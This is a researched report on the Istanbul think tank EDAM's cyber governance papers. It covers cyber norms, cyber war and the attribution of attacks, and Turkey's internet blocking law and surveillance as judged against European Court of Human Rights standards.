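# EDAM's research on cyber governance and digital democracy

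## The think tank, its cyber programme and its publications

The Centre for Economics and Foreign Policy Studies, or EDAM after its Turkish initials, is an independent think tank in Istanbul. It publishes policy research on Turkey's foreign relations, security, economy and energy. For about a decade it has also published on cyberspace: how states attack and spy on one another through computer networks, how Turkey blocks and monitors the internet, how disinformation spreads, and where Turkey's data should be stored. Most of this work consists of short policy papers in English, Turkish or both.

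### Organisation and money

Sinan Ülgen, a former Turkish diplomat, founded EDAM in 2005, according to On Think Tanks' *Ekonomi ve Dış Politika Araştırmalar Merkezi*, a directory entry that classes it as a non-profit with no institutional affiliation. Ülgen has a degree in computer science and economics and worked in the team that negotiated Turkey's customs union with the European Union. EDAM's *Executive and Supervisory Board* lists him as director and Tacan İldem as chairman. İldem is a retired ambassador who served as a NATO Assistant Secretary General from 2016 to 2020. Ülgen was previously chairman, according to an older biography, Institut Montaigne's *Sinan Ülgen*.

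Ülgen also founded and manages Istanbul Economics, a consultancy that advises international companies on entering the Turkish market, political risk and regulatory affairs. The general manager of Istanbul Economics Research, a market research company, sits on EDAM's board. There is no sign that clients shape the papers, but the overlap is relevant when EDAM advises Turkey on how to regulate social media platforms or cloud providers.

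According to EDAM's *Institutional and Legal Structure*, an executive board of 16 runs the centre, though the published list of board members has 15 names. The centre also has an advisory board of Turkish and European opinion leaders and a permanent professional staff. Academics are the largest group on the executive board, which also includes a retired air force general, a journalist, lawyers and company managers. EDAM's money comes from project funding, matching grants and institutional donations, and it splits costs with its partners on joint projects. The document gives no amounts and doesn't list donors, so finding out who paid for the cyber work means checking each paper.

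EDAM's *About Us* lists cyber policy as one of six main research areas, alongside foreign policy and security, Turkey-EU relations, energy and climate, economics and globalization, and arms control. EDAM's *Research* page groups all its work under four headings, one of which is "Cyber Governance & Digital Democracy". EPIN, a Brussels-based network of European think tanks, uses the same phrase in *Turkey*, its entry for EDAM. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Centre for Economic and Foreign Policy Studies (EDAM)*, describes a narrower purpose, which is to produce studies that support Turkey's integration into the EU. Several of EDAM's cyber papers reflect that orientation by assessing Turkish law against European standards.

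It is harder to tell how much of a standing programme there is behind the heading. EDAM's *Research Team* lists a director for the foreign policy programme but none for a cyber programme, and it omits the people who wrote most of the early cyber papers. The list may be out of date, since it also omits Ulaş Akkaya, whom EDAM describes as one of its researchers and who wrote its latest cyber paper with Ülgen. Output has come in bursts. EDAM held a third cybersecurity workshop with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, in 2022, and published six papers on disinformation between March and September 2023. Its catalogue has only two later papers. One is on artificial intelligence and middle powers, and the other is *Cloud Strategy & Data Localization* (Akkaya and Ülgen, 2026), published in July 2026.

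### The numbered papers

EDAM numbered its early cyber papers as a series. The oldest one traced is 2016/3, *Cross-Border Data Transfers and Data Localization* by Ünver and Kim (2016), published in June 2016. Its cover reads "EDAM Cyber Policy Paper Series", as does that of 2017/1, Kasapoglu's *Cyber Security* (2017). The series name had changed by December 2017, when Kasapoğlu's *Hayaletlerin İzlerini Sürmek* (2017), roughly "Tracking the Ghosts", was published in Turkish as 2017/4 under the name *Siber Politikalar ve Dijital Demokrasi*. The papers of April 2018 use the English counterpart, "Cyber Governance and Digital Democracy".

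The programme's subjects widened along with its name. After work on data transfers, cyber conflict and the tracing of attackers, EDAM published a group of papers in April 2018 on how state security measures affect citizens. *National Security vs. Online Rights and Freedoms in Turkey* (Ergun, 2018) covers Turkish blocking and monitoring, and *Politics of Digital Surveillance, National Security and Privacy* (Ünver, 2018) covers surveillance in democracies and autocracies. A further paper, numbered 2018/3 (EDAM, 2018), sets out the tests that the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) applies when a state limits rights in the name of security. Its author is probably Yeşil Deniz, since Ergun cites a "Deniz, Y." for a paper of the same year.

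The nine numbers in the table stand for seven studies, because a translation can get its own number. *Dijital Gözetleme, Milli Güvenlik ve Özel Hayatın Gizliliği Siyaseti*, by Ünver (2018), is number 2018/4 and is the Turkish text of 2018/2. In July 2018, Ünver's *Dijital Açık Kaynaklı İstihbarat ve Uluslararası Güvenlik* (2018) was numbered 2018/7, and its English version, *Digital Open Source Intelligence and International Security* (Ünver, 2018), was numbered 2018/8.

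| Number | Date | Author | Language | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016/3 | June 2016 | Ünver and Kim | English | Data transfers and data localization |
| 2017/1 | June 2017 | Kasapoglu | English | Cyberspace as a domain of conflict |
| 2017/4 | December 2017 | Kasapoğlu | Turkish | Attribution of cyber attacks |
| 2018/1 | April 2018 | Ergun | English | National security and online rights in Turkey |
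| 2018/2 | April 2018 | Ünver | English | Digital surveillance and privacy |
| 2018/3 | April 2018 (upload date) | EDAM, probably Yeşil Deniz | English | Standards of the ECtHR |
| 2018/4 | May 2018 | Ünver | Turkish | Translation of 2018/2 |
| 2018/7 | July 2018 | Ünver | Turkish | Turkish version of 2018/8 |
| 2018/8 | July 2018 | Ünver | English | Open source intelligence |

Six numbers remain untraced: 2016/1, 2016/2, 2017/2, 2017/3, 2018/5 and 2018/6. Some of them may be language versions of papers in the table, so fewer than six studies may be missing. It is also unclear whether the numbering continued after 2018/8. The cover of the 2026 paper by Akkaya and Ülgen reads only "Policy Paper", with no number.

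Akın Ünver, a political scientist at Kadir Has University in Istanbul, wrote or co-wrote three of the seven studies. He was an EDAM board member in 2016, and by 2018 he also had an Oxford affiliation. Can Kasapoğlu, EDAM's defence analyst, wrote two, and Doruk Ergun, a research fellow, wrote one. Ülgen wrote none of the numbered papers in the table, and the covers list no series editor. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published his own study from those years, on the governance of cyberspace, in January 2016. His EDAM papers on disinformation and the cloud are from 2023 and 2026.

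Several of the papers are meant as introductions. Kasapoğlu describes the attribution paper as an entry-level reference to encourage more writing in a young field, and Ünver subtitles the one on open source intelligence "A Primer". Ergun's paper is closer to original research, presenting a chronology of Turkish statutes and institutions alongside the political crises of the same years.

The US-based Chrest Foundation is named as a funder in 2018/1 and 2018/4. Because 2018/4 is a translation of 2018/2, the acknowledgement covers the research behind both. The evidence that Chrest also funded 2018/3 is weaker, since "Chrest" appears only in the file name on EDAM's website. The file name of 2018/8 contains "Bosch", which suggests funding from the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, but this is unconfirmed. Both of Kasapoğlu's papers acknowledge support without naming a funder in the text,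 presumably because a logo identified the funder. If Chrest did fund 2018/3, its money supported a coherent set of papers on surveillance and rights, roughly as one would expect at a think tank whose research subjects depend on project grants.

### Who should run the internet, and where Turkey stands

EDAM's papers use terms from both sides of an older dispute over internet governance. Ergun calls for an "all-stakeholder approach" to Turkish internet policy. Eight years later, Akkaya and Ülgen look for ways to strengthen Turkey's digital sovereignty, its ability to control the data, networks and digital services it depends on.

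Multi-stakeholder governance means that governments, companies, technical bodies and civil society run the internet together. Its best-known institution is ICANN, which manages the domain name system and the allocation of internet addresses. The master's thesis *Can Turkey's cybersecurity governance be linked to a specific cyber governance model?* (2024) recounts that the US government created ICANN in 1998 as a non-profit corporation. State-centred, or multilateral, governance leaves decisions to governments, preferably inside an intergovernmental body. Its supporters tend to favour the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in which every member state has one vote and companies have none.

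Tuba Eldem, a political scientist at Fenerbahçe University in Istanbul, sorts states by these preferences in *The Governance of Turkey's Cyberspace* (2019). She puts the United States and European countries in the multi-stakeholder camp and calls China, Russia and Iran "cyber-sovereignists". Western governments speak of cyber security, which concerns networks, systems and data, while Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers what people read and write. In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan brought a code of conduct for information security to the UN General Assembly. A convention text of the same year, which Eldem quotes, lists "psychological campaigns" meant to destabilize a society among the main threats. This definition is broad enough to cover both foreign propaganda and domestic criticism. The Western camp has had its own credibility problems since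 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States and its closest intelligence partners.

Eldem claims that Turkey belongs to neither camp and is a "swing state". The term comes from earlier work by Ebert and Maurer, who used it for countries that have not yet decided which model to back and have enough weight to tip the global outcome.

The evidence on the Western side is mostly diplomatic and military. Turkey stated a preference for the multi-stakeholder model in its 2013 and 2016 cyber security strategies. It ratified the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention in 2014 and joined NATO's cyber defence centre as a sponsoring nation in 2015. Its armed forces take part in NATO's cyber exercises. At the UN Human Rights Council, Turkey belonged to the core group behind resolutions on human rights online, and in 2016 it declined to vote for Russian and Chinese amendments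 that would have weakened one of them.

The evidence on the other side includes Turkey's vote at a 2012 conference in Dubai for new telecommunications rules that would have given the ITU a larger role in running the internet. Among the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, only Mexico and South Korea backed the rules. There is also a lot of domestic evidence. According to figures Eldem collects, the number of blocked websites rose from about 40,000 in 2013 to more than 115,000 in 2016. Turkey accounted for over half of all removal requests that Twitter received worldwide between 2014 and 2017, and for roughly 73% of the legal demands in the first half of 2018. Twitter complied with 18% of the Turkish requests in that half-year.

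The facts are solid, but "swing state" is an odd term for Turkey, because a swing state is undecided. In Eldem's account, Turkey looks fairly consistent on each subject. It sides with NATO on defence and cybercrime, and is close to Russia and China on what citizens may say and read. The timing does not suggest wavering either. The Dubai vote came before the domestic crackdown that began in 2013, and Turkey made its formal commitments to the multi-stakeholder model during the crackdown, so its diplomacy and domestic policy moved in opposite directions over the same few years.

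Later scholarship is divided on whether Turkey still sits in the middle. Several works from 2021 and 2022, including further work by Eldem, kept it there. The 2024 master's thesis *Can Turkey's cybersecurity governance be linked to a specific cyber governance model?* concludes that Turkey has moved to a clearly state-centred model in which non-state actors have almost no role. It draws on a content analysis of the national cyber security strategy for 2020 to 2023 and a reading of the laws that followed, including new rules on social media, civil society and disinformation. A master's thesis carries less weight than a journal article, and this one accepts that relations with NATO and Europe have stayed relatively stable, which was half of Eldem's case. On control of content, though, the thesis is more convincing, because the later laws all increase state control and Eldem had already placed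 Turkey near Russia in this area.

The thesis also finds strong similarities between Turkey's approach and that of the EU, whose regulation of data and platforms has become more interventionist and has served Turkey as a model. If that is right, Eldem's placement of Turkey on a single scale between the US and China is too simple, because a government can borrow European rules and still censor. Turkey presents itself as aligned with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. *Türkiye's Tripartite Digital Regulation* (2026), a legal study, looks for contradictions between the country's data protection law, its competition law and Law No. 5651, the internet law under which it blocks websites.

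## How states behave in cyberspace: norms, cyber war and attribution, 2016 to 2018

EDAM's first cyber papers deal mostly with what states do to one another through computer networks, and much less with Turkey's own internet. Their intellectual background is *Governing Cyberspace* (Ülgen, 2016), which set out an agenda for international rules. EDAM did not publish this report, but Ülgen was EDAM's chairman as well as a visiting scholar at Carnegie Europe in Brussels when he wrote it, and an EDAM research assistant helped him. Microsoft supported the publication.

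### Ülgen's case for American and European leadership

Ülgen starts from the premise that technology has developed faster than policy. A cyber norm is a shared expectation, usually not legally binding, about how states should behave in cyberspace, and in early 2016 he found few of them. He compares the situation to the early nuclear age, except that nothing stops cyber weapons from spreading. He counts only two states with nuclear weapons a decade after their first use (there were three, since Britain tested a bomb in 1952), while many governments and non-state groups already had tools for cyber attack. Planners also cannot predict the damage, because malicious code copies itself and can spread into civilian systems. Ülgen warns that without agreed rules on what counts as an armed attack and how the victim may respond, a cyber conflict could escalate into a conventional war.

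He scores each proposal on how likely the United States and the EU are to agree on it and on how much their agreement would matter globally. The scores are his own estimates. "Zero-day exploits" in the last row are attacks that use software flaws the developer has not yet fixed because they are not publicly known.

| Proposal | Likelihood of US-EU agreement | Global impact |
|---|---|---|
| Bring all states into the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention | High | High |
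| Norms for exporting surveillance technology | High | High |
| Trade penalties for those who profit from economic cyber espionage | High | Medium |
| Norms for governments' access to data held by companies | Medium | High |
| A new multilateral instrument to prevent cybercrime | Medium | High |
| A stronger NATO policy on cyber deterrence | Medium | High |
| Limits on zero-day exploits | Low | Medium |

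Ülgen thinks a general agreement on cyber war is unlikely and suggests a narrow one that would put hospitals, power grids, traffic control, food supplies and financial infrastructure off limits. He would start with bilateral talks because Washington regarded a multilateral code as unenforceable.

Microsoft has good reason to want governments to report software flaws instead of hoarding them. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, used four zero-day exploits, all against flaws in Microsoft's Windows. The review board that the White House set up after the Snowden leaks had also recommended that the government normally get such flaws fixed.

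Ülgen argues that the United States and the EU should lead because they have the economic and technological edge, had already adopted cyber strategies, and agree on more than their quarrel over surveillance suggests. This is the weakest part of his argument, and he supplies much of the evidence against it. The United States had avoided talks on cyber weapons because it believed it was ahead, and it was widely thought to have built Stuxnet with Israel. Ülgen hoped that attacks on American targets were changing minds, especially the theft of over 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office. He was also encouraged by a September 2015 agreement in which the United States and China made mutual promises on cyber security and economic espionage.

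His proposals have had mixed results. NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations at its Warsaw summit in July 2016, a step he had thought possible. The World Trade Organization has adopted no penalty for cyber espionage. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention, one of the instruments he had proposed, but without the leadership he thought it needed. Russia initiated it, and the United States did not sign when it opened for signature in October 2025.

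### Why power and deterrence are hard to measure

Kasapoğlu (2017), in *Siber Güvenlik*, the full Turkish text of 2017/1, discusses how to assess cyber power. Defence analysts can compare two countries' missile defences from open sources, but he argues that they cannot compare cyber capabilities this way because reliable data are scarce and nobody has settled what to count. The number of hackers a country trains is a poor guide. He prefers to define cyber power broadly, as all the capabilities and resources a state can use to reach its political and economic goals, including those that make its own infrastructure resilient. This definition is sensible, but it provides no way to rank two states, and Kasapoğlu does not attempt a ranking.

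He borrows a comparison with sea power from the political scientist Joseph Nye. Fleets are too expensive for any non-state group to control the oceans, but cyberspace is cheap to enter, so small states and private groups can do real damage there. The most advanced states also have the most to lose, because their economies and armed forces depend on networks.

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it will fail or do the attacker more harm than good. A state under cyber attack may not know whom to threaten. Even if it does, a military response may strain the law of armed conflict, and the government still has to persuade its public and other states that it has the right target. Accusing an attacker without responding further can look weak. Relying on defence alone would amount to a "cyber Maginot line", and a government that lets companies strike back risks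 losing control of events. Kasapoğlu explains why the old theory fits cyberspace badly but does not offer a new one, leaving a full treatment of deterrence to another study.

He also believes that cyberspace favours the attacker, and he expects offensive skill to decide who wins the competition. But he qualifies this with the example of Estonia. In 2007, during a dispute between the Estonian government and the country's Russian minority, a wave of cyber attacks that most observers blamed on Russia stopped many services. Estonia did not change its policies, and NATO's cyber defence centre opened there in 2008. The attacks achieved only disruption, which suggests that an advantage in breaking into systems is less useful politically than it seems.

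### What would count as cyber war

In *Siber Savaş*, which EDAM published in Turkish in September 2017 as 2017/2, Kasapoğlu (2017) discusses a cyber attack as war only if it has physical effects that could kill people or destroy property on a large scale, such as a blackout or the sabotage of an industrial control system. He excludes crime, espionage, propaganda and election interference, even when a state is responsible. Malware that disables a power grid, however, may have much the same outcome as a missile strike on it. By this standard, he finds that no cyber war had yet taken place.

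Even a very destructive attack would raise unsettled legal questions, several of which Kasapoğlu takes from Ülgen's report. States would have to agree on which infrastructure is critical, when an attack triggers the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and whether the victim may respond against a state that used a proxy. They would also have to distinguish military from civilian targets, although both often use the same networks. NATO has deliberately kept its answer vague. Its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said in 2016 that a cyber attack can trigger the alliance's collective defence clause but does not always do so.

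Kasapoğlu reviews the existing types of arms control (ceilings on numbers, bans on use, limits on testing, and bans on production and stockpiling) and finds problems with applying each to cyber weapons. The same code can serve civilian and military purposes, and spying often helps prepare sabotage. The spyware Duqu, for example, contributed to Stuxnet, and it is unclear whether a treaty against weapons like Stuxnet would also cover Duqu. The biggest obstacle is verification, since states will not let inspectors search their computers. Kasapoğlu expects any treaty to end up like the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective inspections. He adds that Russia and the United States gave up chemical weapons once they no longer thought they needed them, and that no leading cyber power thought this about cyber weapons.

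Kasapoğlu's main forecast is that cyber operations will matter most in combination with other forces. His example is Israel's 2007 air raid on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor, in which the attackers reportedly broke into Syria's air defence network and manipulated its radars. The evidence for the hacking is second-hand, from trade publications and defence analysts. A better example came in February 2022, when Russia disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network as its troops invaded Ukraine. That attack supported a conventional war, much as he had predicted.

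For Turkey he recommends early investment, a clear diplomatic position while the rules are still unsettled, and a proper debate about offensive capabilities, which he thought the country lacked. He does not discuss how a state should build such capabilities while pressing for limits on them, and neither does Ülgen in his agenda for NATO.

### Tracing an attack to a state

Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyber attack and which state, if any, was behind it. In *Chasing The Ghosts*, the English summary of 2017/4, Kasapoğlu (2017) describes a "huge gap between technical and political attribution". The full Turkish text explains where the gap comes from, using the attacks on Estonia and a fictional case by the American researcher Herbert Lin.

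In Lin's story someone takes over a US Defense Department computer system in San Francisco. An investigation can then look for three different things.

1. **The machine.** The traces lead to the computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. Somebody had hijacked it from another computer in Greece. The attacks on Estonia had the same feature, since they came from computers in countries such as the United States, Peru and Egypt. Following the chain may require the police of several countries to cooperate, and it ends at a device.
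2. **The person.** A man called George was using the computer in Greece. Technical data alone may not prove this, just as a car's involvement in an accident does not prove that its owner was driving. Investigators look for habits, including the rhythm of a person's typing, and combine them with ordinary intelligence work. How much evidence is enough varies between states, and even between agencies of the same state.
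3. **The responsible state.** George has a Chinese passport and belongs to a Russian hacker group. The group's leader is a friend of the head of the FSB, Russia's security service, and the two recently discussed the San Francisco site over dinner. China, Greece and Russia all have some connection to the attack, and nothing in the computers settles which of them, if any, is to blame.

Kasapoğlu distinguishes direct attribution, where the attackers' ties to a state are clear, from indirect attribution, where those ties are unclear. He thinks indirect attribution is more common, because proxies make it easy for a state to deny involvement. He cites the case of Estonia, in which governments could accuse Russia, but no institution or norm was strong enough to hold it responsible. Whether to make the accusation is then a political choice. EU Cyber Direct's *Three tales of attribution in cyberspace*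 supports him, describing the decision to blame a state as often more political than legal.

Kasapoğlu is probably too gloomy in treating the lack of agreement on what to trace as a basic flaw, because a network administrator needs to find the machine, a prosecutor the person, and a foreign ministry the state. He himself notes that in practice each search helps the others. For instance, if the machines are in a country with few capable hackers, the list of suspects is short.

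His warning about false trails has held up better. He feared that attackers would plant evidence to frame someone else, and that a state with a policy of striking back would then hit the wrong target. Two months after the paper came out, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Researchers found that traces in it pointing to North Korea were fake, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

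In August 2008 an explosion hit the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan oil pipeline in eastern Turkey. Ülgen cites a 2014 press report that blamed Russian hackers, but adds "if true". In 2017/1 Kasapoğlu goes further and says Turkey had likely suffered a cyber attack with physical effects. But German journalists and industrial security specialists had disputed the story by mid-2015. The explosion is therefore weak support for a claim about Turkey's exposure, particularly from an author so alert to the problems of attribution.

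### Evidence that anyone can collect

Ünver's July 2018 primer covers open-source intelligence, which uses information legally available to the public and can also provide evidence of what states do, alongside hidden network traces. He groups the methods into text analysis, mapping and satellite imagery, network analysis and the forensic study of images. Commercial satellites, social media posts and location data let private citizens do work that once required an intelligence agency. He describes how Ushahidi, a non-profit technology company, used witness reports to map events in Kenya's 2007-2008 crisis, and how a Harvard programme worked with aid organisations to map conflicts in Darfur and Congo.

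The same methods can expose a government. Kasapoğlu had mentioned the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014 as another hard case of attribution. Volunteers at the investigative group Bellingcat used photos and videos posted online to trace the missile launcher to a Russian brigade, and in May 2018 the official international investigation reached the same conclusion. Location data can also expose a government by accident, as in January 2018, when the fitness app Strava's public map of users' exercise routes revealed the outlines of military bases.

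Ünver thinks states are at a disadvantage here. Technology companies pay data analysts better, government purchasing is slow, and many of the civilians who do this work distrust the state. Leaks also hurt governments more, because they have more to hide. But as public data grows, so does the amount of junk and deliberately misleading material, so analysts need ways to verify content and establish who produced it, which is itself an attribution problem. Open sources are also better for identifying people and military units than for reconstructing a hack, because a missile launcher on a public road can be photographed and an intrusion into a server usually cannot.

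The primer is less reliable on prediction. Ünver cites serious research on forecasting political violence from newspaper text. But his source for a claim about Indian diplomats' tweets and their support for Narendra Modi is a 2010 conference paper on blogs, published four years before Modi became prime minister.

### The UN talks and the problem of enforcement

The main forum for cyber norms has been a series of UN expert groups, which first met in 2004 at Russia's suggestion. The 2014-2015 group agreed that existing international law applies in cyberspace, that states must not use proxies for wrongful acts, and that they should try to stop others from launching attacks from their territory. The next group ended without agreement in June 2017, largely because of disputes over how the law on self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict applies.

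The talks split in 2018, when the General Assembly set up a Russian-sponsored working group open to all member states and another expert group backed by the United States. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the earlier norms. A second open working group finished in July 2025 with an agreement on a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which was due to hold its organisational session by March 2026. The talks have not settled the old dispute over whether the voluntary norms are enough or states need a binding treaty, as Russia wants.

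Public attribution became more common over the same years. Earlier, the United States had mostly acted alone, as when it imposed sanctions on North Korea in January 2015 over the hacking of Sony Pictures. In December 2017, the month of Kasapoğlu's attribution paper, the United States and several allies blamed North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware. Governments jointly accused Russia in February 2018 over NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world, and in May 2022 over the attack on Viasat. Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut write in a December 2023 background paper for the think tank ORF America that states increasingly work with private security experts to identify attackers. RAND (2017) explored creating an independent global body for attribution, but governments still make these accusations themselves.

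None of this shows that norms restrain states. *The Attribution Dividend* (2024), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, concludes that international law and voluntary norms have not effectively prevented harmful behaviour, and that sanctions against the main offenders are largely exhausted. This fits Kasapoğlu's prediction that no effective system of punishment would emerge soon.

The best reply is that norms allow a victim to describe an attack as a violation and not merely an injury, which makes it easier to win allies and justify a response. EU Cyber Direct explains that attribution in international law serves to establish the rights and obligations of the affected states and, where appropriate, to impose consequences. SWP recommends raising the attackers' costs through resilience, better forensics and joint technical investigations, which is also easier among states that agree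 on what is unacceptable. This reply is reasonable, but it means accepting that a norm has little effect by itself.

The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the US-Chinese agreement that encouraged Ülgen. Washington had also threatened sanctions shortly before the two presidents made the deal, so the norm alone cannot explain the temporary decline. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

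## Turkey's internet law, surveillance and online rights: the papers of April 2018

Of the three papers of April 2018, Ergun's covers Turkish practice in the most detail. *Online freedoms and the European Court of Human Rights* (Deniz, 2018) explains the European standards for judging that practice, and Ünver asks why governments find it easier to expand surveillance than to supervise it. Yeşil Deniz, a research assistant at EDAM, wrote the paper on the Court (2018/3) with funding from the Chrest Foundation.

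### How Law No. 5651 works

A Turkish court punished someone for an online post years before the country had an internet law. In December 1997 Ankara police broke up a protest by visually impaired people, and 18-year-old Ali Emre Ersöz criticised the police on a forum. He received a deferred 10-month sentence for insulting the security forces.

Law No. 5651 of May 2007 set rules specifically for the internet. Article 8 allows the authorities to block a site if there is "sufficient suspicion" that its content amounts to one of eight crimes: encouraging suicide, sexually abusing children, facilitating drug use, supplying substances harmful to health, obscenity, prostitution, facilitating gambling, and crimes against the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic.

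A judge decides whether to block a site during a criminal investigation, and a court decides during a trial. In urgent cases a prosecutor can block a site for up to 24 hours without asking a judge. But if the site or its host was abroad, TİB, the body that also ran interception, could issue the order. In the law's first two years the authorities blocked over 2,500 sites, and TİB ordered over 80% of the blocks without a court. The most common grounds were sexual abuse of children (42%) and obscenity (37%).

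The law doesn't define "sufficient suspicion", and Ergun reports that courts rarely gave reasons for a block, so a site's owner might not know what to contest. Many precautionary blocks became permanent without a court ruling on the content, and TİB stopped publishing information on blocked sites in 2009. The blocks were also very broad. YouTube was unavailable for over two years from 2008, and when Google tried to get around the ban, the regulator blocked more of its addresses and cut off Google Maps, Docs and Translate. The ban was also ineffective. Erdoğan, then prime minister, said that he and others could still get onto YouTube.

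### The amendments of 2014 and 2015

The Gezi Park protests, which spread through social media in the summer of 2013, alarmed the government. So did a corruption investigation that reached several ministers that December, while recordings of senior politicians leaked online. In February 2014 parliament amended the law to make every access provider join a new union, which had to carry out blocking orders within four hours. TİB's president could block content first and seek a judge's approval afterwards. Hosting providers had to keep traffic data for up to two years, instead of six months. The amendment also required the authorities to prefer removing content to blocking a whole site, but it set no deadline for lifting a block after a judge overturned it.

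In March 2015 parliament added Article 8/A. It let TİB remove content or block a site at the request of the prime minister's office or a ministry when delay could endanger life, property, national security, public order, crime prevention or public health. Providers again had four hours to comply and faced fines of up to 500,000 lira if they refused.

This amendment undermines one of Ergun's main claims. He writes that the crimes listed in the Internet Law play little or no role in national security, because terrorist propaganda and recruitment come under the Anti-Terror Law and other statutes. That is true of the eight crimes listed in 2007, but it was no longer true of the law as a whole when he wrote, as his own account of the 2015 amendment shows. The 2017 block of Wikipedia, which he says the government should have justified better, was based on Article 8/A. In June 2026 BTK used the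 same article to block the X accounts of many LGBTI+ groups and of the Human Rights Association, according to Işılay (2026), in *Türkiye'de çok sayıda LGBTİ+ örgütünün X hesabına erişim engeli getirildi*.

Ergun has better evidence for a related claim, that national security is not the main reason for Turkish censorship. National security accounts for only 6.2% of Turkey's requests to Google to remove content since 2012. But that share rose from 1% in the first half of 2015 to 16% in the second, and requests to Google are a poor guide to which sites the state itself blocks.

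### Attacks, leaks and the end of TİB

Between June 2015 and January 2017, terrorist attacks by the Islamic State (ISIL), the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) and others killed over 500 people in Turkey. Ergun gives 14 examples of internet restrictions that followed attacks and political crises.

| Date | Event | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2015 | ISIL suicide bombing in Suruç | Blocks on 173 web addresses, including 38 news sites |
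| 13 March 2016 | Car bombing in Ankara by a PKK offshoot | Slowing of Facebook and Twitter, blocks on 214 addresses |
| 8 October 2016 | Leak of the energy minister's emails | Blocks on Google Drive, GitHub, Dropbox and OneDrive |

Throttling, or slowing a site until nobody can use it, leaves its users with no formal decision to appeal. Officials gave conflicting explanations. Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım called such measures temporary security precautions, while a senior official told Reuters that heavy traffic after an attack slows the internet by itself. The regulator argued more clearly that people who share images of an attack help the terrorists, whether they mean to or not.

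Ergun thinks terrorism and conflict increased the authorities' demand for control. That explanation fits Article 8/A and the throttling, but not the number of blocked sites. By the incomplete count he uses, the authorities blocked 36,287 sites in 2014, before the worst attacks, 27,812 in 2015 and 5,212 in roughly the first nine months of 2016. Blocking peaked after the protests and the leaks, in the year an amendment made it easier. Political threats to the government probably explain more of the increase than terrorism does.

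On 15 July 2016 part of the army attempted a coup. The government blamed the network of the preacher Fethullah Gülen and closed TİB a month later by emergency decree. BTK, the telecommunications regulator, took over TİB's powers and could demand compliance within two hours, but still had to seek a judge's approval within 24 hours. BTK's president, an interested party, claimed that 85% of TİB's staff had ties to the network. There is other evidence that TİB was out of control. A 2014 inquiry had found that the state monitored 509,516 people in 2012 and 2013, and that someone had wiped the records of earlier years.

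After the coup attempt, prosecutors treated use of the encrypted messaging app ByLock as evidence of membership in the network. By the end of 2017 the authorities believed that up to 11,480 people might have been wrongly accused, because someone had redirected their devices to ByLock's servers. In 2023 the ECtHR ruled in *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* that Turkish courts had violated the Convention by treating use of the app as almost automatic proof of guilt.

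This history supports Ergun's best argument, that weak oversight threatens security as well as rights. If the government is right about TİB, its enemies ran the state's surveillance system for years and no outside body was in a position to notice.

He makes five recommendations:

1. Give the public a say, explain blocking and surveillance decisions, and improve digital literacy.
2. Involve opposition parties, civil society, academics and companies in making policy.
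3. Treat security as one priority among several, and use milder measures such as education where possible.
4. Bring laws and court practice into line with the European Convention on Human Rights.
5. Set up independent oversight of surveillance and censorship, ideally with equal seats for all parties in parliament and help from outside experts.

The first two proposals are the least convincing, because Turkey had already tried something like them. In 2010 officials, companies and civil society groups agreed on 13 principles for the internet, including narrower blocking and more transparency. Ergun himself reports that the state failed to follow most of them. Unlike consultation, an oversight body with legal powers might bind the state. But equal seats would take away the governing party's majority on that body, and he does not explain why the party would agree to this.

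### The European Court's three-part test

Deniz provides the legal standard for the fourth recommendation. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression. A state may limit either right only if the measure passes three tests in order.

- **Lawful.** The measure must have a basis in national law, and that law must be accessible and clear enough for people to foresee its consequences.
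- **Legitimate aim.** The state must pursue one of the aims listed in the Convention, such as national security or the prevention of crime.
- **Necessary in a democratic society.** The measure must answer a pressing social need and be proportionate, which means that the state must choose the least intrusive means available.

A state that fails one test loses the case, and the Court does not have to consider the next. Governments seldom lose on the second test because the Court usually accepts a claim of national security. Most of the argument is therefore about necessity.

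Deniz applies the test to three cases, of which *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) is the most relevant to Law No. 5651. A court in Denizli ordered a block on one website that allegedly insulted Atatürk. The site was hosted on Google Sites, and TİB said it could only block the whole service. Yıldırım, who had nothing to do with the offending page, lost access to his own website. The ECtHR found a violation of Article 10 at the first step of the test. The law did not make such a broad block foreseeable and gave an executive agency too much discretion, and nobody had told Google or let it respond. Ergun says the court found the block disproportionate. Deniz's reading is more exact, and the difference matters in practice because Turkey has to rewrite the law to fix this kind of defect, not just ask its judges to be more careful.

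Deniz therefore asks for a law that requires judges to assess proportionality, requires the authorities to notify the people affected, and lists milder measures, such as a correction. Deniz also wants Turkey to publish the number of blocked sites. These proposals largely follow those of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. They are more usable than Ergun's because parliament could adopt them clause by clause.

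Deniz overstates the share of ECtHR judgments on Turkey in 2017 that found a violation of Article 8. The court delivered 116 judgments and found violations of Article 8 in four and of Article 10 in 16. The paper gives these as 6% and 14%, but four of 116 is about 3%, and four of the 99 judgments that found any violation is still only 4%. Ergun's statement that roughly 17% of the judgments concerned expression or privacy is consistent with the correct figure.

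Deniz also discusses a challenge to British mass surveillance that was still before the Court, and considers whether the Court would reject mass surveillance as such or accept it and examine the safeguards. In 2021 the Court's Grand Chamber held that states may intercept communications in bulk, but that Britain had violated the Convention, partly because no independent body authorised the interception.

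### Why oversight falls behind

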